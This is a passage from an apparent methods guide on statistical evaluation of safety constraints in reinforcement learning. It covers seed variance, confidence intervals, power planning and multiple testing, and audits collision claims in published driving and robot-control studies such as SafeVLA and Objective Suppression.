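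A rate ratio expresses the effect as a proportion, which helps when tasks have very different baseline rates. For one pair of policies with $K_1$ and $K_0$ independent incidents, the ratio *R* has the approximate interval

$$R\times\exp\Big(\pm1.96\sqrt{\tfrac1{K_1}+\tfrac1{K_0}}\Big).$$

The driving agents in the earlier exposure example had 6 and 10 collisions in 1,000 episodes each. The ratio of these counts is 0.6, with an interval from 0.22 to 1.65. The formula needs several incidents in each arm and fails if either count is zero.

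To compare training procedures, the spread between seeds has to replace the counts. The standard error of $\ln R$ becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1r_1^2}+\frac{s_0^2}{n_0r_0^2}} .$$

The ten-seed experiment also has a ratio of 0.6, with an interval from about 0.28 to 1.3. Pooling would have given an interval from 0.48 to 0.75.

Resampling by seed, a form of the bootstrap, doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution. The researcher draws ten seeds at random from each arm, with replacement, keeps all the episodes of each seed drawn, and recalculates the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the interval is the range of the middle 95% of the differences. Resampling individual episodes would repeat the mistake of pooling. Resampled data contain only the kinds of policy that the original seeds produced, so there must be enough seeds to represent the full range of policies.

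A mixed model estimates both layers of chance together. With $x_i=1$ for a constrained seed and 0 for a baseline seed, it assumes

$$K_i\sim\text{Poisson}\big(T_i\,e^{\alpha+\beta x_i+u_i}\big),\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\tau^2),$$

where $u_i$ makes some seeds safer than others and $e^\beta$ is the rate ratio. This is useful when seeds have unequal exposure or the experiment covers several tasks. With few seeds, though, the estimate of τ can easily be too small, which makes the interval too narrow. If every seed has the same exposure, a t-interval on the seed averages is simpler and usually gives a similar answer.

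### False differences between identical agents

Current practice grew out of demonstrations that one set of runs can appear to outperform another even when both use the same algorithm. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. Comparing the groups' learning curves gave p = 0.0016. Colas and colleagues presented readers with results for "Algo1" and "Algo2", with five seeds each and a Welch p-value of 0.031, before revealing that both were the same program.

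Colas and colleagues then measured how often such false positives happen. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference. With five seeds per group, the bootstrap found a significant difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and Welch's test did so slightly more than 5% of the time. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 seeds. A researcher with enough baseline runs can repeat this check on incident rates, which may vary quite differently from reward.

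The other main source of current practice is Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that typical comparisons, based on three to ten runs, were too noisy to rank the algorithms reliably. They recommend reporting confidence intervals from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples runs separately within each game. When all 26 games were combined, these intervals were reliable with about ten or more runs but too narrow with three.

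Colas and colleagues build their procedure around significance tests, while Agarwal and colleagues avoid them because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show the size of the effect and readers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. For incidents, an interval is more useful, because a designer learns much more from "between 0.3 points worse and 1.9 points better" than from "not significant".

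Later advice has mostly been to use more seeds. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) studied DQN, a standard algorithm, on a small navigation task where about 5% of runs did very badly. A set of ten runs includes none of these failures about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}=0.60$), which makes both the average and the interval look too good. About 30 runs were enough to estimate the average on that task. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, concluded from its own experiments that bootstrap intervals need at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment.

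These numbers differ because the tasks, summary measures and distribution shapes differ. Incident rates often have a long tail of bad runs, so numbers that are enough for smooth, bell-shaped scores are likely to be too low for incident rates.

Running more seeds of one configuration also doesn't capture the variance from hyperparameter tuning. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated entire hyperparameter searches on image, text and protein-binding tasks, and found that the choice of hyperparameters added about as much variance as the starting weights. A claim about a method after tuning ideally needs several independent searches, because running ten seeds of one chosen configuration tests only that configuration.

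### The CRAX seed study

Tomilin and colleagues trained each of eight methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight CRAX tasks. They calculated the half-width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the mean, then averaged it over methods and over reward and cost. The average was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

The averages combine tasks with very different half-widths. With 10 seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but around 30% on Point Push, Walker Pathway and Spider Lift. On the hardest tasks, it stayed near 30% even with 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

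On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. An interval based on three runs can't show that their similarity is a coincidence, because it estimates the spread from those same runs.

Tomilin and colleagues use ten seeds and conclude that seeds past five add little on most tasks. That may be reasonable for ranking methods with large differences in reward, but it isn't a general rule for incidents. Their percentages mix reward with cost, and a multiplier that holds cost near its limit probably makes cost less variable than reward. The percentages also describe the uncertainty in each method's mean, and the difference between two methods is less certain than either mean. If each mean is uncertain by 22%, a 20% reduction in cost could easily be chance.

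### The interquartile mean

To limit the influence of outliers, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of runs and averages the rest. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) adopted it because it is less sensitive to seed outliers than the ordinary mean.

For safety, the outliers may matter most. Consider two invented training procedures with 20 seeds each.

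| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rates | 18 policies at 0.5%, 2 at 30% | 20 policies at 1% |
| Interquartile mean | 0.5% | 1% |
| Mean | 3.45% | 1% |
| Worst policy | 30% | 1% |

A's interquartile mean collision rate is half of B's, but its ordinary mean is more than three times as high. The interquartile mean excludes the two dangerous policies because it discards the five highest rates, which include theirs, and the five lowest.

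Patterson and colleagues saw failures of this kind. On a task with a cliff, a few DQN agents learned to jump off it immediately in every episode. They argue that removing such agents ignores the algorithm's shortcomings. They also argue that the interquartile mean is most useful across collections of tasks, where a few trivial or impossible games can distort an average. Even there, using it to measure incidents requires care, because it discards the runs with the highest costs, which probably come from the tasks where safety is hardest.

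A paper that uses the interquartile mean should therefore also report the ordinary mean, every seed's incident rate and the share of seeds above a rate fixed in advance. In procedure A, 2 of 20 policies have incident rates above 5%, and the binomial interval for that share is about 1% to 32%. Agarwal and colleagues' performance profile, which plots the share of runs above each score, can also be used with incident rates to show the policies with dangerously high rates.

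Patterson and colleagues also suggest tolerance intervals, which describe the range of individual runs instead of the uncertainty of their average. In the simplest one-sided version, a researcher with 29 seeds can be 95% confident that at least 90% of future runs will be no worse than the worst one observed, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. This calculation ignores the noise in each policy's test results.

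### Pairing seeds and start states

If the two arms share some of their luck, comparing them pair by pair removes it. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the condition. When both arms have a standard deviation of *s* and the correlation between paired results is ρ, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{2s^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

Pairing therefore reduces the standard error of the difference if ρ is positive and increases it if ρ is negative. With ten pairs, it also leaves 9 degrees of freedom instead of 18, which raises the t multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.10 to 2.26.

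| Correlation between paired seeds | 95% interval for the reduction, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.41 to 2.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.06 to 1.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 to 1.18 |

Training both agents with the same seed often creates little correlation between their results. The seed fixes only the sequence of random numbers. After the first update, the constrained agent acts slightly differently from the unconstrained one, so it reaches different states and uses the next random numbers in different situations. If its code also draws random weights for a cost network, the two agents may even start with different policies. Agarwal and colleagues add that some calculations on graphics processors vary between runs even when the seed is fixed.

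Sharma found an exception in a simulated economy, where a learning government set taxes with or without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one objective, the estimated change in wealth inequality was −0.039, with an interval of −0.052 to −0.027 when the runs were analyzed as pairs and −0.097 to 0.018 when they were treated as independent. Sharma suggests that each seed led to one of a few tax regimes, and that adding the basic income rarely changed which one. Calculating ρ from the paired results would show whether the same holds for a robot's training. Pairing seems most promising when both arms fine-tune copies of the same set of pre-trained policies.

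Shared start states in testing are easier to justify, because the policies are already fixed and both face the same traffic or obstacle layout. If *b* of *m* paired episodes are unsafe only without the constraint, and *c* only with it, the reduction is $(b-c)/m$ and its standard error is

$$\frac1m\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{m}} .$$

In Bolla's test of a filter on robot arms, *b* was 50 and *c* was 3 in 200 pairs. If the pairs are independent, the reduction of 23.5 percentage points has an interval of about 17 to 30. The same pretrained model ran with and without the filter, so there was no training difference to average over. When the two conditions have separate training runs, shared start states reduce only the noise from testing.

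### Planning seeds and episodes

Before training, the researcher should choose the smallest reduction Δ worth detecting. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the number of seeds per arm is approximately

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}\Big(\sigma_b^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\Big).$$

In the collision example, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.2% requires the following.

| Test episodes per seed | 100 | 250 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
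|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds per arm | 71 | 47 | 36 | 32 |

No amount of testing brings the number below 32. The size of the reduction matters more. With 1,000 episodes per seed, detecting a 50% reduction takes about 23 seeds per arm, and detecting a 20% reduction takes about 144. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, reports the same steep increase: with a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per arm, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99.

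The best balance between seeds and episodes depends on what each costs. If one training run costs as much as *C* test episodes, the cheapest design tests each policy on

$$m=\sqrt{C\,\frac{p(1-p)}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

episodes. For training runs of 10 million steps and test episodes of 1,000 steps, *C* is about 10,000, and the collision example gives *m* ≈ 1,100.

With ten seeds per arm, the experiment had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true reduction of 0.8 points. Only an observed fall of at least 1.1 points, or 56% of the baseline rate, would have been significant, so any significant result would have exaggerated that reduction. If small experiments are published mainly when their results are significant, the literature will therefore overstate how well constraints work.

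The formula needs an estimate of $\sigma_b$, usually from a pilot study. Small pilots tend to underestimate $\sigma_b$. Colas and colleagues show that a plausible underestimate from a five-seed pilot could lead a researcher to plan 7 seeds when the experiment needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot seeds, and more seeds in the final experiment than the formula gives. If 20 is too many for a pilot, published results for individual seeds on a similar task can provide a starting value.

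When incidents are very rare, it also helps to calculate how many to expect in the evaluation. A policy that collides on average once in 10,000 episodes will usually have no collisions in 1,000, so the researcher needs far more episodes or a substitute measure, such as the closest distance to an obstacle.

### Many tasks and metrics

A suite of eight tasks with three levels each gives 24 chances to find a significant reduction. If the constraint does nothing and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive in either direction at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{24}$, or 71%. Reporting only the tasks where incidents fell would make an ineffective constraint look useful.

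The simplest protection is to name one main outcome before training, such as the average of the log rate ratios over all tasks. Averaging ratios keeps a task with thousands of incidents from outweighing the rest. The researcher can resample seeds within each task and arm to get an interval for the effect on those tasks, but not on tasks in general. Tasks with no incidents in one arm need a different summary, such as the difference in rates.

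For separate claims about individual tasks, Colas and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 24 tests, a result is significant only if p < 0.002. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

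Metrics such as collisions, episode cost and the zero-cost share are usually correlated, so correcting for all of them as if they were independent is too strict. It is better to choose one main outcome and label the others as supporting evidence. A claim that a constraint reduces incidents *and* preserves task success requires both parts to hold, so each can be tested at the 5% level without correction. To show that success was preserved, the researcher has to set a tolerable loss in advance, perhaps 3 percentage points, and show that the confidence interval excludes a larger one, because a non-significant fall is not enough.

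Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another on a randomly chosen task. In the collision example, if results follow a bell curve, a constrained run has a lower measured collision rate than a baseline run about 68% of the time. This probability is easy to interpret but ignores the size of the difference, so a procedure that is usually slightly safer and occasionally disastrous can still score well.

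## Auditing collision claims for driving agents and robots

A reader auditing a published claim checks what the researchers counted, over what exposure, against which baseline, and with how much tuning, training and repetition. The reader can then judge how much of the reported reduction can be attributed to the constraint, given the study's design.

An unreported detail is different from a mistake, which is something the paper's own numbers contradict. If a paper leaves out its learning rates, the reader can't tell whether the researchers chose them fairly.

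### Forecasting violations in recorded traffic

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested whether driving agents become safer when they receive a forecast of their next violation. A separate network predicts how many steps remain before that violation, up to 60 steps ahead. The agent receives this forecast along with its usual lidar readings, speed and waypoints.

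The traffic comes from two collections of recorded driving, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan. The researchers replayed the recordings in a simulator where other road users could react to the agent, so no result comes from the agent driving a real vehicle. The agent receives a penalty of 2 for colliding with a vehicle or pedestrian, and the same penalty for leaving the road.

They trained five constrained algorithms with and without the forecast, using 3.84 million steps and four seeds, and tested them on 1,000 new scenarios per dataset. Each cell below gives the result without the forecast, then with it. An asterisk marks a difference the paper reports as significant at the 5% level.

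| Algorithm | Waymo cost | Waymo success | nuPlan cost | nuPlan success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52* | 0.88 → 0.82* | 3.26 → 1.33 | 0.79 → 0.78 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 2.03 → 1.54* | 0.81 → 0.90* | 1.57 → 1.15* | 0.72 → 0.66* |
| TRPO with PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.67 → 0.92* | 2.49 → 5.17* | 0.52 → 0.71* |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60* | 0.82 → 0.83 | 1.56 → 3.52 | 0.92 → 0.74* |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25* | 0.89 → 0.93 | 3.24 → 2.75* | 0.78 → 0.85* |

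The forecast lowered cost in seven of the ten comparisons, but also raised success in only four of those. On nuPlan, it more than doubled cost for two algorithms. Even the best agents were far less safe than the recorded human drivers, whose replayed driving had a cost of 0.16 on the Waymo scenarios and 0.07 on nuPlan.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that the benefit depends on the algorithm and the dataset. For safety-critical uses, they recommend PPO with a multiplier and the forecast. With this combination, cost fell in all four tests, whether agents drove in the dataset they were trained on or in the other one. But the success rate fell in three of the four, including from 0.65 to 0.49 when Waymo-trained agents drove in nuPlan.

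The forecast also seemed to help when the researchers added random noise to the lidar readings. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to over 10 at fairly low noise levels without the forecast, but stayed below 3 with it.

The paper does not report collisions separately, so a fall in cost could mean fewer collisions or less time off the road. Cost per scenario is also hard to convert into cost per kilometre. The paper reports route completion, the distance driven as a share of the recorded route, but one average of 0.62 has a standard deviation of 3.66. A share between 0 and 1 cannot vary that much, so a few extreme values must be distorting the average.

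The significance tests pair the two agents' results on the same 1,000 scenarios and treat each scenario as a repetition. The paper does not explain how the four seeds were combined. As with pooled episodes, the p-values therefore apply to these trained policies, not to the training procedures.

The effect sizes are a clearer problem. The paper defines the effect size as $r=|z|/\sqrt n$, where *z* is the test statistic and *n* is the number of pairs. Suppose the forecast turns *b* failures into successes and *c* successes into failures. Then

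$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},\qquad r=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{n(b+c)}}\le\sqrt{\frac{b-c}{n}} .$$

For PPO with a multiplier on the Waymo scenarios, success rose by 9 percentage points, so *r* can be at most $\sqrt{0.09}=0.30$. The paper reports 0.85. The researchers may have divided by the number of scenarios whose outcome changed, instead of all 1,000. With 98 improvements and 8 declines, that calculation gives 0.85. A value calculated this way would show that the changes were mostly in one direction, but not that the effect was large.

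Every agent in the study had a constraint, so the results can't show how many incidents a constraint prevents. The study does test the forecast, using the same training budget and policy network sizes across the agents compared. It doesn't report the learning rates, cost limit or tuning budget. A further control that gives the agent forecasts shuffled between scenarios would help check whether the information matters, and not just the extra inputs.

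### Objective Suppression

Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, proposed a method that reduces the influence of reward on learning wherever danger is likely. A safety network estimates the future violations $Q_i$ of each constraint *i*, and the learning rule multiplies the reward term by

$$\exp\Big(-\kappa\sum_i Q_i\Big).$$

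With κ = 3, the reward keeps its full weight when the predicted violations are zero, but only 22% when they sum to 0.5. The researchers added this rule to Recovery RL, an existing method in which a second policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high. They compared it with Recovery RL alone and with a fixed penalty.

In the first task, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. Each method ran for 20 million steps with five seeds. The second task used Safe Bench, a set of simulated driving scenarios, with 200,000 steps and three seeds. The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

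| Task | Method | Reward | Collisions | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Fixed penalty | 1,134 | 69.7 ± 32.7 | 0.39 collapses |
| Robot | Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.47 ± 1.88 | 0.42 collapses |
| Robot | Objective Suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.36 ± 0.75 | 0.43 collapses |
| Robot | Objective Suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.93 ± 0.67 | 0.54 collapses |
| Driving | Fixed penalty | 159 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 63.0 out of lane |
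| Driving | Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 33.4 out of lane |
| Driving | Objective Suppression | 83 | 0.078 ± 0.008 | 13.0 out of lane |

On the robot task with κ = 3, Zhou and colleagues highlight a 33% reduction in collisions compared with Recovery RL, with 5% less reward. With five seeds, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to 4.4 collisions, which narrowly includes zero. The evidence is stronger at κ = 1, where the interval is about 1.2 to 5.8.

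There were fewer collisions with κ = 1 than with κ = 3, which is odd because a larger κ suppresses reward more. The researchers leave a fuller study of κ to future work.

On the driving task, there were 68% fewer collisions than with Recovery RL, but Recovery RL's three seeds differed so much that the interval for the difference runs from −0.24 to 0.56 collisions. The reduction compared with the fixed penalty is much clearer, with an interval of 0.33 to 0.62.

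The driving agent also made less progress. Zhou and colleagues call the loss of reward small, but reward was 33% lower than with Recovery RL and 48% lower than with the fixed penalty. Reward on this task comes from progress along the route. If reward is a fair measure of distance, collisions per unit of distance fell by about 51% compared with Recovery RL, instead of 68%.

The number of test episodes is unclear. The paper mentions 50 rollouts (test runs of the policy) for each method. A collision ends the episode, so each rollout has at most one, and an average over three seeds with 50 rollouts each would be a multiple of 1/150. The multiples nearest to the reported 0.078 are 0.073 and 0.080, so the reported figure must come from a different number of rollouts or a weighted average.

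Comparing the method with Recovery RL best isolates the effect of the suppression rule, because the method is built on Recovery RL. The researchers searched for good penalty weights on the robot task but do not report how many configurations they tried for each method. Recovery RL proved extremely sensitive to the weight on avoiding collapse. The researchers also omitted Recovery RL's original pre-training on demonstrations, which might have made it a stronger baseline. They did not train an agent on reward alone, so the total effect of the constraints is unknown.

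Four of the six researchers worked at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and they also tested a variant of the method on the company's own driving data. They report that, compared with Recovery RL, the variant improved the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38%, and increased the distance travelled.

Both percentages come from simulation based on data from thousands of miles of real driving. The researchers then deployed the method on a real fleet and report that its performance mirrored the simulation. They give no mileage, incident counts or comparison fleet, so a reader can't calculate an incident rate for real vehicles.

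### Robots fine-tuned under a constraint

Vision-language-action models, like those in Bolla's filter tests, are large pretrained robot controllers. They usually learn first by imitating demonstrations, and researchers may then fine-tune them by reinforcement learning. Auditors have to check whether the unconstrained model received the same fine-tuning as the constrained one.

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a Lagrange multiplier to fine-tune a vision-language-action model on simulated household tasks, in which a robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. (This is a different group from the one that compared safe algorithms in 2022.) The robot incurred cost for getting stuck or colliding in corners, hitting objects it had seen earlier, disturbing fragile or unstable items, and touching dangerous equipment.

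One baseline, FLaRe, fine-tunes a model on task reward alone, and a second version adds a cost penalty. The table gives success rates followed by the mean cost per episode.

| Model | Find | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, imitation only | 0.43 / 13.5 | 0.86 / 10.3 | 0.14 / 14.0 |
| FLaRe, reward only | 0.82 / 12.4 | 0.91 / 7.1 | 0.61 / 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a penalty | 0.75 / 4.8 | 0.92 / 7.5 | 0.45 / 18.2 |
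| SafeVLA, with a multiplier | 0.87 / 1.9 | 0.93 / 0.4 | 0.64 / 8.1 |

The paper's main result is an 83.58% reduction in cost compared with FLaRe. This matches the reduction in the three tasks' combined cost, so it depends mostly on the fetching task, which accounts for 69% of FLaRe's total. The average of the three tasks' separate reductions is 87%.

The size of the reported reduction also depends on the cost limit the researchers chose. They set it at 20% of FLaRe's final training cost, so cost would fall by about 80% if the multiplier worked as designed. They also tried limits of 10% and 50% on the finding task, and stricter limits produced lower costs.

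The fetching task shows why equal fine-tuning matters. FLaRe succeeded far more often than the starting model, but its safety cost was three times as high. SafeVLA's safety cost was 81% below FLaRe's but only 42% below the starting model's. Using the starting model as the unconstrained baseline would therefore have hidden much of the constraint's effect.

The main text gives training lengths of 15 million steps for the two simpler tasks and 25 million for fetching, but no separate figures for FLaRe. Zhang and colleagues based their cost limit on FLaRe's converged cost, which suggests that they trained FLaRe until its results levelled off. If both models had the same steps, scenes and tuning, an auditor can attribute most of the reduction to the constraint.

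The training scenes need checking because they had a large effect. Training with the same constraint in simple one-room scenes raised cost on the finding task from 1.9 to 5.0 and lowered success from 0.87 to 0.65. If FLaRe had trained in easier scenes, part of SafeVLA's advantage would come from the scenes.

One test comes close to comparing the models at equal success, because the researchers gave them instructions and goals that made success almost impossible. SafeVLA had a mean cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe and 14.6 for an imitation-trained model. Completing less of the task can't explain the difference, but moving less may, since the researchers observed that SafeVLA often explored for a while and then largely stopped.

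The SafeVLA paper also claims that the model's safety is largely independent of task success. The correlation between the two was −0.18 with a p-value of 0.014, and the paper concludes that there was no correlation because its threshold was 0.01. But missing such a strict threshold doesn't show that the two are uncorrelated, and the result would have been significant at the usual 5% level.

The researchers do not give the number of seeds in the main text. They also ran the constrained policy on a physical robot and report that it avoided obstacles effectively, but they give no incident counts or comparison with an unconstrained policy.

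In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) claim that their newer method improves on SafeVLA. They train a safety network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation. In states that seem safe, the policy learns from reward alone, and in other states it learns only to become safer. They tested it on five simulated tasks with 200 episodes each, and report 57% less cost than SafeVLA on average.

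The paper states that every method started from the same pretrained model and had the same number of environment steps and updates. Some of its results are hard to reconcile with that. Its unconstrained model had costs of 13.2 on the household navigation task and 14.1 on the household fetching task. In the SafeVLA study, the starting model had costs of 13.5 and 14.0 on the corresponding tasks, and reward-only fine-tuning raised the fetching cost to 43.4. On a task with a small wheeled robot, the unconstrained model's success rate was 0.30, about the same as the paper gives for a model trained only by imitation.

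These matches suggest that the unconstrained model may have had little or no reinforcement learning. In that case, comparing it with ShieldVLA would combine the effects of the safety method and the extra training. But the matches could be coincidences, and the two papers define success differently.

The comparison with SafeVLA avoids this problem if both methods received equal training, but Tayal and Nambi report three seeds for their own method and only single values for SafeVLA. The 57% figure is also hard to reproduce from their results, where the five reductions average 47% and the reduction in total cost is 55%.

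Another experiment helps separate the effect of the new safety network from that of the switching rule. On the wheeled-robot task, SafeVLA had a cost of 14.6 and a success rate of 0.34. Using the new safety network as an ordinary penalty lowered cost to 7.8 and left success at 0.33. Switching between reward and safety then lowered cost slightly, to 6.9, and raised success to 0.54. Most of the cost reduction therefore came with the new safety network and its training data, while nearly all of the success gain came from the switching rule.

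### Measuring safety on real roads

Researchers can run enough simulated episodes to observe many collisions, but collisions on real roads are so rare that even a large reduction takes a long time to detect.

Suppose two fleets each drive a distance *D*, with collision rates $r_0$ and $r_1$. If collisions are independent, the distance that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level is approximately

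$$D=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(r_0+r_1)}{(r_0-r_1)^2}.$$

When the second rate is half of the first, this simplifies to $D\approx47/r_0$. Police in the US record roughly 2 crashes per million vehicle miles. At that baseline rate, each fleet would have to drive about 23.5 million miles, and one fleet would have about 47 crashes and the other about 24. If each fleet had 100 cars and each car drove 50,000 miles a year, the trial would take nearly five years.

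| Event | Baseline rate | Miles per fleet to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash | About 1 per 100 million miles | 4.7 billion |
| Police-recorded crash | About 2 per million miles | 23.5 million |
| Hard braking (invented rate) | 1 per 1,000 miles | 47,000 |

The first two rates are round national figures. A real trial should use the latest official rate for the same kind of road and the same definition of a crash. Even then, the trial would compare only two particular policies, because every car in a fleet usually runs the same software.

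Researchers therefore often count more frequent events, such as near misses and hard braking, in place of collisions. They may define a near miss by time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. A researcher might count every case below 1.5 seconds as a near miss.

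These substitutes are useful only if a change in them predicts a change in collisions. If both percentages from Nuro's driving data are relative changes over the same distance, harsh braking fell by 38% but collisions fell by only 2%, so the number of collisions per harsh-braking event rose by 58% (0.98/0.62 = 1.58). Perhaps the new policy mainly removed unnecessary braking, or perhaps many of the collisions involved no braking. Measuring only harsh braking would have exaggerated the policy's effect on collisions.

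The evidence may also be much stronger for one percentage than for the other. By the formula above, detecting a 38% reduction takes about 88 events in the baseline group, while detecting a 2% reduction takes about 39,000. Testing both policies on the same simulated scenes would lower these numbers, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how many collisions they observed.

Real fleets also differ in where they drive. Suppose every car has 4 crashes per million miles in the city and 1 on the motorway. A baseline fleet that splits its miles equally between the two has a rate of 2.5. A constrained fleet that drives 80% of its miles on the motorway has a rate of 1.6, which is 36% lower even though the constraint does nothing. Differences in weather and time of day can have the same effect.

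Other software changes and differences in incident reporting can also distort the comparison. A company may release a constraint together with better object detection, and both could reduce crashes. A fleet's sensors may record every light contact, while police records omit many minor crashes. The best remedy is to randomly assign vehicles to two software versions that differ only in the constraint, drive them on the same routes over the same period, and detect incidents in both groups by the same rule.

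### The audits side by side

| Question | Violation forecasts | Objective Suppression | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was counted? | Collisions and leaving the road, combined | Collisions, collapses and lane departures | Several kinds of household violation | Total cost, and success without a violation |
| Over what exposure? | 1,000 scenarios per dataset | Unclear for the robot; 50 rollouts for driving, details unclear | Episodes | 200 episodes per task |
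| Main baseline | Same constrained algorithm without forecasts | Recovery RL | Reward-only fine-tuning | SafeVLA |
| Tuning | Not reported | Penalty search on the robot task; budgets not reported | Several fixed penalties tried; budgets not in the main text | Settings listed; tuning budget not reported |
| Training budget | Equal | Equal | Not stated separately for the baseline in the main text | Stated as equal, but doubtful for the unconstrained model |
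| Seeds | Four, but the tests treat scenarios as repetitions | Five for the robot, three for driving | Not in the main text | Three, for its own method only |
| Real-world evidence | None | Fleet deployment without figures | Physical robot without incident counts | None |
| Contradicted by its own numbers | Effect sizes for success are too large | A "small" loss of reward is 33% | p = 0.014 taken to show no correlation | The 57% average reduction |
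| Credit to the constraint | Cannot be estimated; forecasts had mixed effects | Fewer collisions than Recovery RL on the robot task at κ = 1; uncertain for driving | Most of the reduction, if training was equal; the chosen limit largely set its size | Lower cost than SafeVLA, mostly from the new safety network on the one task that separated the parts |
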